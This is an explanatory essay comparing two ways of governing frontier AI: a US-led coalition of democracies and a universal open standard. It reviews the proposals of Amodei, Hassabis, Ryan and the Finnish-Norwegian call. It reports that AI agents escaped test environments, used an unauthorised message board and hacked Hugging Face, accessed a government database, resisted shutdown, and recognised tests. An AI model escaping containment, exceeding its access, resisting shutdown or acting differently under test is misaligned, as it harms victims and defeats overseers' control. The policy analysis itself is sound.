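# A US-led coalition of democracies or a universal open standard: two models for governing frontier AI

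## What the two models are and what they would govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few developers make these models, and governments disagree about who should write the rules for them and who should enforce those rules. One answer is a *coalition regime*, in which a limited group of states, chiefly the United States and allied democracies, agrees on rules and gives its members certain benefits that it may deny to others. The other is a *universal open standard*, a set of published rules or test methods that any state or developer may adopt and help write, and that no single country controls.

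### Frontier AI and the companies that make it

In November 2023, 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement to work together on the risks of the most advanced AI. They described frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can carry out a wide range of tasks, along with some narrower systems, according to ZDNET's *China and US part of multilateral pact to collaborate on AI risks*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply "general-purpose" to models and systems that perform many kinds of task in many contexts, and that people often adapt to particular uses. This range of uses makes rules difficult, because a regulator can't ask what a frontier model is for as it would with a drug. The same skill that lets a model repair security flaws, for example, also helps an attacker find them.

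OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the most powerful developers, are American companies or parts of one. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, also lists smaller laboratories: Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany, Domyn in Italy, Sakana AI in Japan and Synthesia in Britain. The industry's other main base is China. A United Nations (UN) scientific panel of 40 AI experts estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). These shares are only a rough guide to where frontier models come from, because developers may train models on computers in other countries. China is the hard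 case for both models because a coalition without it leaves out the second-largest concentration of computing power, and a universal standard needs the United States and China, which are rivals, to accept the same text.

### Risks that cross borders

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as changes in the labour market. International proposals concentrate on a shorter list, and people who disagree about who should govern frontier AI largely agree on its dangers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a coalition of democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he asks for tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Ryan rejects Amodei's coalition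 as too narrow but accepts his account of the scale of the danger. The governments and companies that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in November 2026 named almost the same risks as Amodei.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in their operations. Some recent intrusions had no human attacker. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Both cases appear in the Center on International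 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Because the developer in the second case was American, no rule for Australian developers could have prevented the intrusion.

Biological weapons are a more uncertain case. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. How much this raises the real danger remains unclear, since advice alone does not remove the practical obstacles to making a weapon. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeats this caution from Bengio and colleagues. The argument for international rules rests less on how likely an attack is than on how far the harm could spread, since, as Ryan points out, a biological weapon threatens populations whatever side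 their governments are on.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or stop it. Rudaw reported that the UN's scientific panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was a small case of the same problem. It began inside OpenAI, and the first outside victim was another company.

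### Five tasks

Governing frontier AI involves five tasks, whoever undertakes them:

- writing the rules;
- testing models;
- deciding on the results;
- enforcing the decisions;
- sharing the benefits.

Keeping the tasks apart is useful because an institution may be good at writing rules but unable to enforce them, or may test models expertly but lack the authority to act on the results.

Writing the rules means deciding which models they cover, which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable. These decisions raise the question of *legitimacy*, which can mean either the right to make rules or the belief, among those bound by the rules, that their makers have that right. A group of states has a clear right to make rules for its own companies, but a government outside the group may not believe it ought to obey those rules.

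Testing has two forms that are easy to confuse. In *conformity assessment*, a developer or an outside body checks that a system or organisation meets a standard, as when a laboratory tries to get a model to help with a pathogen. In *verification*, one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, as when inspectors check whether a rival state has trained a model it did not declare. Those inspectors face a government that may wish to deceive them. Even conformity assessment has become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

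Someone must also have the authority to act on a test result. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers, and those announced in May 2026 provide for evaluating models before release. In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any licence or permit requirement. Officials can therefore examine a model but have no power under that order to keep it off the market. Amodei, by contrast, compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they fail a test.

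Enforcement is simplest at home, where a government can fine a company or ban its product. Abroad, its main tool is *export controls*, national laws that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking equipment or models to foreign buyers. *Enforcement reach* is the set of developers and states that a regime can force to comply, including those that never joined. Export controls can extend that reach only to buyers who need the goods and cannot get them elsewhere.

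The benefits to share include chips, access to models, testing tools and scientific help. Some are *club goods*, which members share and can withhold from non-members. Chips are club goods, and so is access to a model that runs on its developer's computers. A published test method is not, because nobody can stop an outsider from using it. A state can cut off all foreign access to a model when the developer is within its jurisdiction. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred all non-Americans from two Anthropic models, according to Chan.

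### The coalition and the standard as ideal types

The table below describes both models in their pure form.

| Task | Coalition regime | Universal open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Members agree on the rules among themselves | Any state or developer may take part in the drafting, and no single country controls the text |
| Testing models | Bodies that the members trust test models by shared methods | Developers or outside bodies in any country test models by the published method |
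| Deciding on the results | Member governments decide, separately or together, whether a model may enter their markets | Each government that adopts the standard decides for its own market |
| Enforcing the decisions | Members apply their own laws at home and export controls to outsiders | Adopting states apply their own laws, and buyers may insist on the standard; nothing compels a state that stays out |
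| Sharing the benefits | Members share chips, models and expertise, and may withhold them from others | Everyone may use the standard and its test methods; chips and models stay with their owners |

These are ideal types, and actual proposals depart from them. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and later admit "less naturally aligned" countries that meet the coalition's standards, and he would like the whole world to join eventually. Ryan goes well beyond a published standard and wants a body with support outside any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control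 of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

A standard lets states judge models by the same criteria, but it doesn't create an institution that can inspect companies or order them to withdraw a model. Supporters of universal rules who want those powers also have to propose a treaty or an agency, and states find it much harder to agree on either than on a standard. A coalition has the backing of its member governments from the start, but the states it leaves out may write their own rules. *Fragmentation* is the growth of separate and incompatible rules, tests or institutions for the same systems. A universal standard is meant to prevent it, though adopters could still cause it by interpreting the same text differently.

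### What "open" means

A standard can be open in that anyone may read it, help to write it, or join the body that keeps it, but it may be open in only some of these ways. Anyone can read the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine partners (*Secure Foundations*, published by Tulsa Today in 2026, reprints its opening). But the signatories resolved to set up working groups "among us", so other governments have no part in them. The Paris declaration of the same month remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but a state that signs it now accepts a text that others wrote.

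A governance process can also consult many groups while leaving control to a few. Six months of consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Companies and researchers could take part in the dialogue, but its mandate comes from the General Assembly, where only states are members.

A universal open standard has to be open to readers and drafters, and no single country may control the body that maintains it. Whether every state must also have a seat on that body is a separate question, but it matters because the body settles disputes over wording and decides when to revise the text. If a few countries hold the final vote, the others could comment on every draft without getting anything changed.

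An open standard also differs from an *open-weight model*. A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer lets others download them, it can no longer withdraw the model. A company can submit its model to tests under an open standard while keeping the weights secret, or publish the weights without following any standard. Open weights still affect how well any standard works, because misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. The developers that signed the Paris declaration acknowledged the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

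### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The choice between the two models dates back at least to the first summit on frontier AI, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Before the summit, Project Syndicate's *Whose AI Revolution?* described the biggest decision for British officials as whether to invite China or limit the meeting to the G7 (the Group of Seven large industrial democracies) and other countries that wanted to safeguard liberal democracy. China took part and, like the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed its signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The reports by Bengio and colleagues grew out of the summit.

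At a closed lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI. No binding outcome followed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

Three weeks later, on 6 and 7 July, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue in Geneva. It was the first international forum on AI in which all 193 member states sat together with companies, researchers and civil society. Governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants saw the session as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only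 one more session, in New York in May 2027. Later in July, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before.

In September, 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. Finland and Norway launched their non-binding call on 21 September with the support of more than 20 leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The next day Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

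On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch government publishes as the Paris Declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed it. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which uses "super intelligence", the term American officials now use for AI. Asked about the declaration the next day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

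## The case for a US-led coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei published the fullest argument for a coalition regime in June 2026, in the last policy section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He reasons that powerful AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power, and that an autocracy could use it to repress people permanently. Democracies can act first because they control the supply of the chips that such AI needs. If they reserve the benefits for members, other countries will want to join. Amodei has a stake in the outcome because he runs one of the companies that the coalition would regulate. His argument uses both current facts and forecasts, but the case for shutting rivals out depends mostly on the forecasts.

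### Military power and repression

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of copies of a system that does most mental work far better than people. He thinks it will probably arrive if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the pattern, observed for more than a decade, that models become more capable as developers use more computing power.

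He then imagines a state with 100 million of these geniuses. It could put 10 million each to work on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. A country without such AI, or even one three years behind, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Amodei therefore objects to treating AI as a matter of trade policy, where a government mainly tries to get other countries to use its technology. He thinks AI will reshape strategy as much as nuclear weapons did, and possibly more. President Trump has expressed a similar belief, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

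All of this is a forecast, and the gap Amodei imagines is much wider than the real one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. Nobody knows whether a lead of several months would decide a war. It might if AI began improving so fast that a few months brought as much progress as three years once did. Amodei has some reason to expect this. He wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of models.

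The argument that better models lead to military dominance is weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software. China could also use AI in more of its factories and hospitals while an American company has the best model, and it isn't obvious which country would then be ahead.

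Amodei's other reason for wanting democracies to lead is that AI could help governments repress their citizens. A ruler who wants to break the law needs people to carry out the orders, and trained soldiers sometimes refuse, but a fully automated army of drones might not. An AI system could also infer the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which a police force could never do by hand. Amodei concedes that the drone army sounds like science fiction today, but he expects AI to make repression deeper and "potentially permanent", because the usual ways of resisting a government would stop working.

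He also worries about democratic governments. At home he wants courts or a legal panel to have the power to switch off autonomous weapons, and he would ban using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. The argument for a coalition therefore assumes that democracies can be held to such limits and that autocracies can't be, or at least won't accept them.

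The case for excluding any country rests mostly on forecasts about war and repression. There would still be a case for common safety rules without them. Amodei compares today's frontier models to aircraft when he explains how to regulate them, but that comparison doesn't support exclusion, since countries sell airliners to their rivals. He wants to keep chips from China because he expects AI to become a weapon and a tool of repression.

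### The lead in chips

The United States currently has a large lead over China in computing power, while the European Union has only about 5% of the world's capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A transatlantic coalition's computing power would therefore be overwhelmingly American. Allies matter more in chip manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States can't close off this supply chain alone, and Amodei wants allied democracies to consider measures like the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, two US export-control proposals that were still pending when he wrote.

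In a paper that sets out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. It attributes the democracies' lead to American and allied innovation and to export controls that both American parties supported. Presenting Anthropic's position in Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) described access to advanced chips and the tools for making them as the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The strategy focuses on hardware largely because governments can stop machines at the border more easily than they can stop researchers from changing employers or ideas from spreading through published papers.

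How well chip controls work is disputed. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories partly to American controls and partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. The democracies are ahead in 2026, but any claim that they will stay ahead is a forecast.

The case for the coalition also depends on its members agreeing quickly. Amodei expects like-minded democracies to be "naturally amenable to joining", and ten governments with similar laws will probably settle on a text sooner than 193 with little in common. But he offers no example of democracies agreeing on binding AI rules at the speed he has in mind. He spends much of his essay complaining about how slowly democracies make policy, and he thinks that even the recent, more serious steps are at least a year behind the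 technology. The argument establishes at most that a small group can start without waiting for its rivals' consent.

### What members would share and promise

Amodei gives the coalition six aims. The first, control of the supply chain, most clearly separates members from everyone else. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. The United States would broaden and tighten its existing controls on exports to China, and other member states would adopt matching controls.

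Members would also coordinate their rules on AI risks. He has in mind the rules he proposes for the United States. Qualified outside testers, either a government agency or private firms the government authorises and inspects, would examine every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could block a model based on their findings, but only for the four dangers the tests cover and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly. If member states adopted compatible versions of these rules, a company could prepare for one set of tests, and regulators could learn from each other's mistakes. Police and intelligence agencies would cooperate more closely against threats such as terrorists using AI to develop a biological weapon.

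This part of the plan doesn't need a closed group. Countries outside the coalition benefit when American models are safer, and the coalition benefits when outsiders test their own models properly. Amodei wants members to coordinate their rules because this makes the rules more effective and less of a burden on industry, but that would be equally true of rules shared by every country.

Access to the benefits is easier to restrict. Amodei suggests using trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic gains faster among members. His main example is medicine. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to win approval in America or Europe, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can now handle. Members could harmonise their approval systems so that companies could test AI-designed drugs faster and in more countries. He also wants members to coordinate on bringing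 AI's benefits to developing countries, although he doesn't say how much of this help would depend on joining the coalition.

Mutual defence would make the coalition close to a military alliance. Members would defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI. Together they would make sure they had enough cyberdefences, drones, automated factories and classified computing power, and would share intelligence gathered with AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the whole proposal as following Cold War logic, a comparison that fits mutual defence better than the proposal's other aims.

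In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants at home. This condition is demanding, because the United States itself had not adopted those safeguards when he proposed it. The last aim is to coordinate members' support for workers and their efforts to stabilise the economy, because Amodei thinks mass unemployment in one country could spread to others as financial crises do. At home, the measures he favours range from insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs to, in a severe case, a tax-funded basic income.

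Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would depend on national laws. Amodei describes no central body that would admit members, inspect them or expel a government that broke its promises. He says the coalition should grow beyond its first democratic members by steadily making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay out. Other countries would then accept its standards to get the benefits, until "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

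Economists' theory of clubs addresses when such incentives work, but whether they would work here is a forecast. Amodei also argues that even if the coalition stops growing, it would leave democracies in the strongest position to contain and outcompete repressive governments. A plan for a universal regime has no comparable fallback if the largest powers stay out. This is one of the coalition's real advantages, though it will persuade only readers who already accept that democracies need to outcompete rivals.

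Amodei proposed an earlier version of this coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy. The June 2026 essay keeps the supply chain controls, the military purpose and the gradual growth, but gives much more room to safety rules and adds cooperation on jobs and explicit limits on what members may do to their own citizens.

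### The lunch at Évian

Amodei soon had a chance to put the plan to heads of government at the G7 leaders' lunch in Évian on 17 June, which about a dozen technology executives attended. Trump brought his secretaries of state, treasury and commerce. The lunch was closed, so the public account of it comes largely from people who spoke anonymously to the American broadcaster CNBC, whose report Constantin summarises.

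Two of these people were CNBC's sources for the joint proposal by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. One of them said that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, and on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. He also wanted them to cooperate against the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. A trade or security minister could begin work on these parts of his essay at once. The source didn't mention the limits on repression or the plans for employment.

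Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two people familiar with the talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI instead proposed an international forum for testing standards and expert analysis. His colleague Chris Lehane said afterwards that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that the United States "certainly could play the lead role" in setting standards. Such an acknowledgement is weaker than an agreement to follow American rules, and the account comes from an executive whose company favours American leadership.

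Several accounts described the lunch as a conversation rather than a negotiation, and it produced no binding commitments. This fits the G7's record on AI. Its Hiroshima AI Process of 2023 and the pledges under Canada's presidency in 2025 led to principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules.

The timing was awkward for Amodei because the American ban on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was only five days old. The ban, which also applied to allies, followed reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide to comply and was still negotiating with the Commerce Department that week. A coalition that promises its members access to American models would have to give them some assurance against a similar cut-off, and Amodei's essay contains none.

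### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, four weeks after the lunch, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes that the United States set up a standards body that could write and apply the rules for frontier AI. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the securities industry, that polices Wall Street under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal government would also oversee the AI body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would come from AI companies. Hassabis wants the budget to be large because the body would have to compete with those companies for staff and pay for the computing power that large tests require.

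The body would first decide which models count as frontier models. It would set a threshold on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and update the threshold as AI improved. Amodei would draw the line by computing power instead, which could miss a capable model trained with little of it. Using benchmarks means that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Developers whose models exceeded Hassabis's threshold would become "Frontier Labs". The body would encourage them to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, maintain strong cybersecurity and pay for enough safety research. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would fall outside the scheme.

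At first, the labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security tests. Testers would measure what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and look for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests often, perhaps quarterly at first. It would consult the labs on the early versions, then later write its own tests without showing them to the labs in advance, so that companies couldn't train models to pass them.

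This voluntary phase would add little to the early access that Trump's executive order of June already allows. The larger change would come once the tests had proved effective and robust, when a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis writes that this requirement could follow "quickly", but he sets no date and doesn't say who would judge that the tests were ready. The rule could cover models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights, so a Chinese or French company that wanted American customers would have to meet it too.

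The body could also tighten its demands if the danger grew, and even coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Hassabis mentions this power only in passing and doesn't explain who could order a slowdown, how long it might last or what would happen to a lab that refused. Still, arranging one through a body under federal oversight might be legally safer than doing so in a private meeting of chief executives, because American antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree among themselves to restrict production. *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, an opinion article in The Tribune, raises this problem with Amodei's plans.

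Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that Amodei and Hassabis both want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that can block a model from the day the agency opens. Hassabis would start with an industry-funded body and voluntary reviews. This is likely to be faster to set up and easier for companies to accept, but a lab could ignore a bad result while the reviews were voluntary.

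Hassabis and Amodei also mean different things by American leadership. In his essay, Hassabis proposes no export controls and lists no countries to exclude. He hopes that an American framework will lead to shared international standards, with access to AI's benefits for everyone. Under his plan, the United States would lead by writing the first rules and controlling entry to a market that developers want. Amodei would have it control the supply of chips as well. A government could accept the body Hassabis proposes without joining Amodei's coalition, and that body's design might serve as a first draft of an open standard if other countries later gained a share in running it.

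The proposal quickly won support, including praise from Altman and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, according to Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told Axios that the administration's response sounded "very positive" and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. In mid-September he and his team were still working to develop it, according to the Tribune's article, which added that he had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to concentrate on governance and the wider questions that advanced AI raises.

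### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September, Amodei changed his mind and came to believe that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He calls the slowdown "pacing", by which he means that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not mean a halt to training.

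Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

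Amodei keeps the coalition in this plan but adds a reason for wanting a lead over China. In June he wanted the lead mainly because it brings power. In September he also wanted it because it gives democracies time to work on safety. He argues that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. With a nine-month lead, for instance, American companies could take six extra months for safety work, but not twelve. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He called for an end to sales of AI chips to China and for penalties on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one. A reader who doubts that AI will decide wars could still accept this argument for export controls, provided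 that the time gained really went into safety.

Under the June essay's proposal, a country could join the coalition only by meeting its standards. In September Amodei also considered agreements with authoritarian governments that would never meet those standards. Of the most ambitious options, he thought a worldwide agreement to pause development was unlikely, and he favoured a global standards body but admitted it would be hard to give it "real teeth".

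On 23 September he took a similar message to the UN Security Council. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. He told the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage the matter alone, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

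Amodei's essays are better evidence of his views than the speech, which on its own might suggest that he had moved towards a universal standard. China is a permanent member of the Council, and a guest who hopes for its agreement is unlikely to open with a plan to deny it chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the last of his three steps as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and he repeated that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Since September, then, his position has been that democracies should negotiate with China over a few shared dangers and keep trying to stay ahead of it in everything else.

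## The case for a universal open standard

No single document sets out a complete universal regime for frontier AI. The best case for such a regime combines an essay that Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, wrote in reply to Amodei, proposals that governments made in autumn 2026, and the methods engineers already use to write international technical standards. The case rests mainly on the claims that harm from AI crosses borders, so rules must apply wherever the risk is, and that states comply more readily with rules they helped to write. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but its proponents offer little evidence for it.

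### Ryan's reply to Amodei

The Toda Peace Institute published Ryan's essay on 13 June 2026. Ryan supports most of Amodei's domestic proposals. He agrees that companies disclosing their safety practices is no longer enough, and that governments should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. He objects to the international part of the plan. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan thinks Amodei overlooks that the nuclear age produced institutions that included rivals, as well as alliances among friends.

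A coalition can keep its own companies from releasing a dangerous model, but one released elsewhere can still harm its citizens. Ryan adds that a catastrophic loss of control could destabilise fragile states, feed violent conflict and make crises harder to manage. He therefore thinks global rules would be more effective as well as fairer.

The attack on Hugging Face in July involved AI systems from both the US and China. The company's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express. A model with fewer restrictions could also help an attacker. A rule that applied only to developers in democracies would cover OpenAI's agents but not the Chinese model.

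This shows that the rules need wide coverage, but not that every state must help write them. A coalition could draft good tests and then press other countries to adopt them, which is roughly what Amodei and Hassabis expect. Ryan needs his second argument, about legitimacy in both senses, to rule that out. He says that those who must comply should have had some part in shaping the rules, which is a claim about the right to make them. He also predicts that the rest of the world won't cooperate with a system that rich countries design and then present to it, which is a claim about what other governments will believe.

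Ryan supports the prediction mainly with the nuclear treaties, which he admits are imperfect and contested. But governments sometimes follow foreign rules they did not help write, usually because they want access to a market. Participation probably matters more for verification. A government can copy another country's test without permission, but inspectors need permission to enter a laboratory, and a state has little reason to admit inspectors from a group that is trying to deny it chips. Ryan concedes that verification has always been difficult for biological and cyber weapons, citing the failed talks on a biological weapons protocol, but treats this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

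Ryan also notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits. Many of them are among the most vulnerable to the dangers Amodei describes. Their hospitals can't absorb a sudden rush of patients, their infrastructure has weak cyberdefences, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan thinks excluding other countries hurts democracies too, because a coalition that claims authority on democratic grounds weakens that claim when it shuts them out of drafting the rules.

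He proposes four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly would open a process devoted to verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
3. The designers of verification would draw on decades of arms control, so that checks could work between rivals with little trust in each other.
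4. A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

A majority of the General Assembly could begin the first step over American objections. The fourth step is much harder, because a restriction would need the cooperation of the states where the developers work, and Ryan doesn't explain how to get it.

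### The Norwegian-Finnish call

In September, a group of governments asked for an institution like the one in Ryan's fourth step but less powerful. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on the 21st. Støre said they were responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies. He compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

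*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the official text from the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluations. UN members should explore creating the international institution.

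The call's wording is weakest on its most ambitious proposals. The leaders say testing should be "mandatory", but they address this demand to companies, and no company can bind its competitors. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. As Hindustan Times points out, the call doesn't create a global testing regime or specify the capability thresholds at which states would meet. Governments would still have to decide, for example, how much help with making a pathogen is too much, and which test measures that help.

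On the day of the launch, the official page listed 22 leaders, representing Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number at 21 countries and the Commission. Other leaders may still sign. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

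These signatories include several Gulf and Central Asian governments that few people would call democratic, so they don't fit the line Amodei would draw between democracies and autocracies. They show that demand for common rules extends well beyond Europe. But they have little direct control over the technology, because the most powerful developers are in countries that didn't sign.

The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch thought the call was too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians had lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that those companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to negotiate a global agreement. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs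 fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His point about delay is hard to answer, but a government can prosecute a company for hacking this year while it negotiates a treaty, and the call's first two demands don't require a new institution.

### Singapore's convention and China's preference

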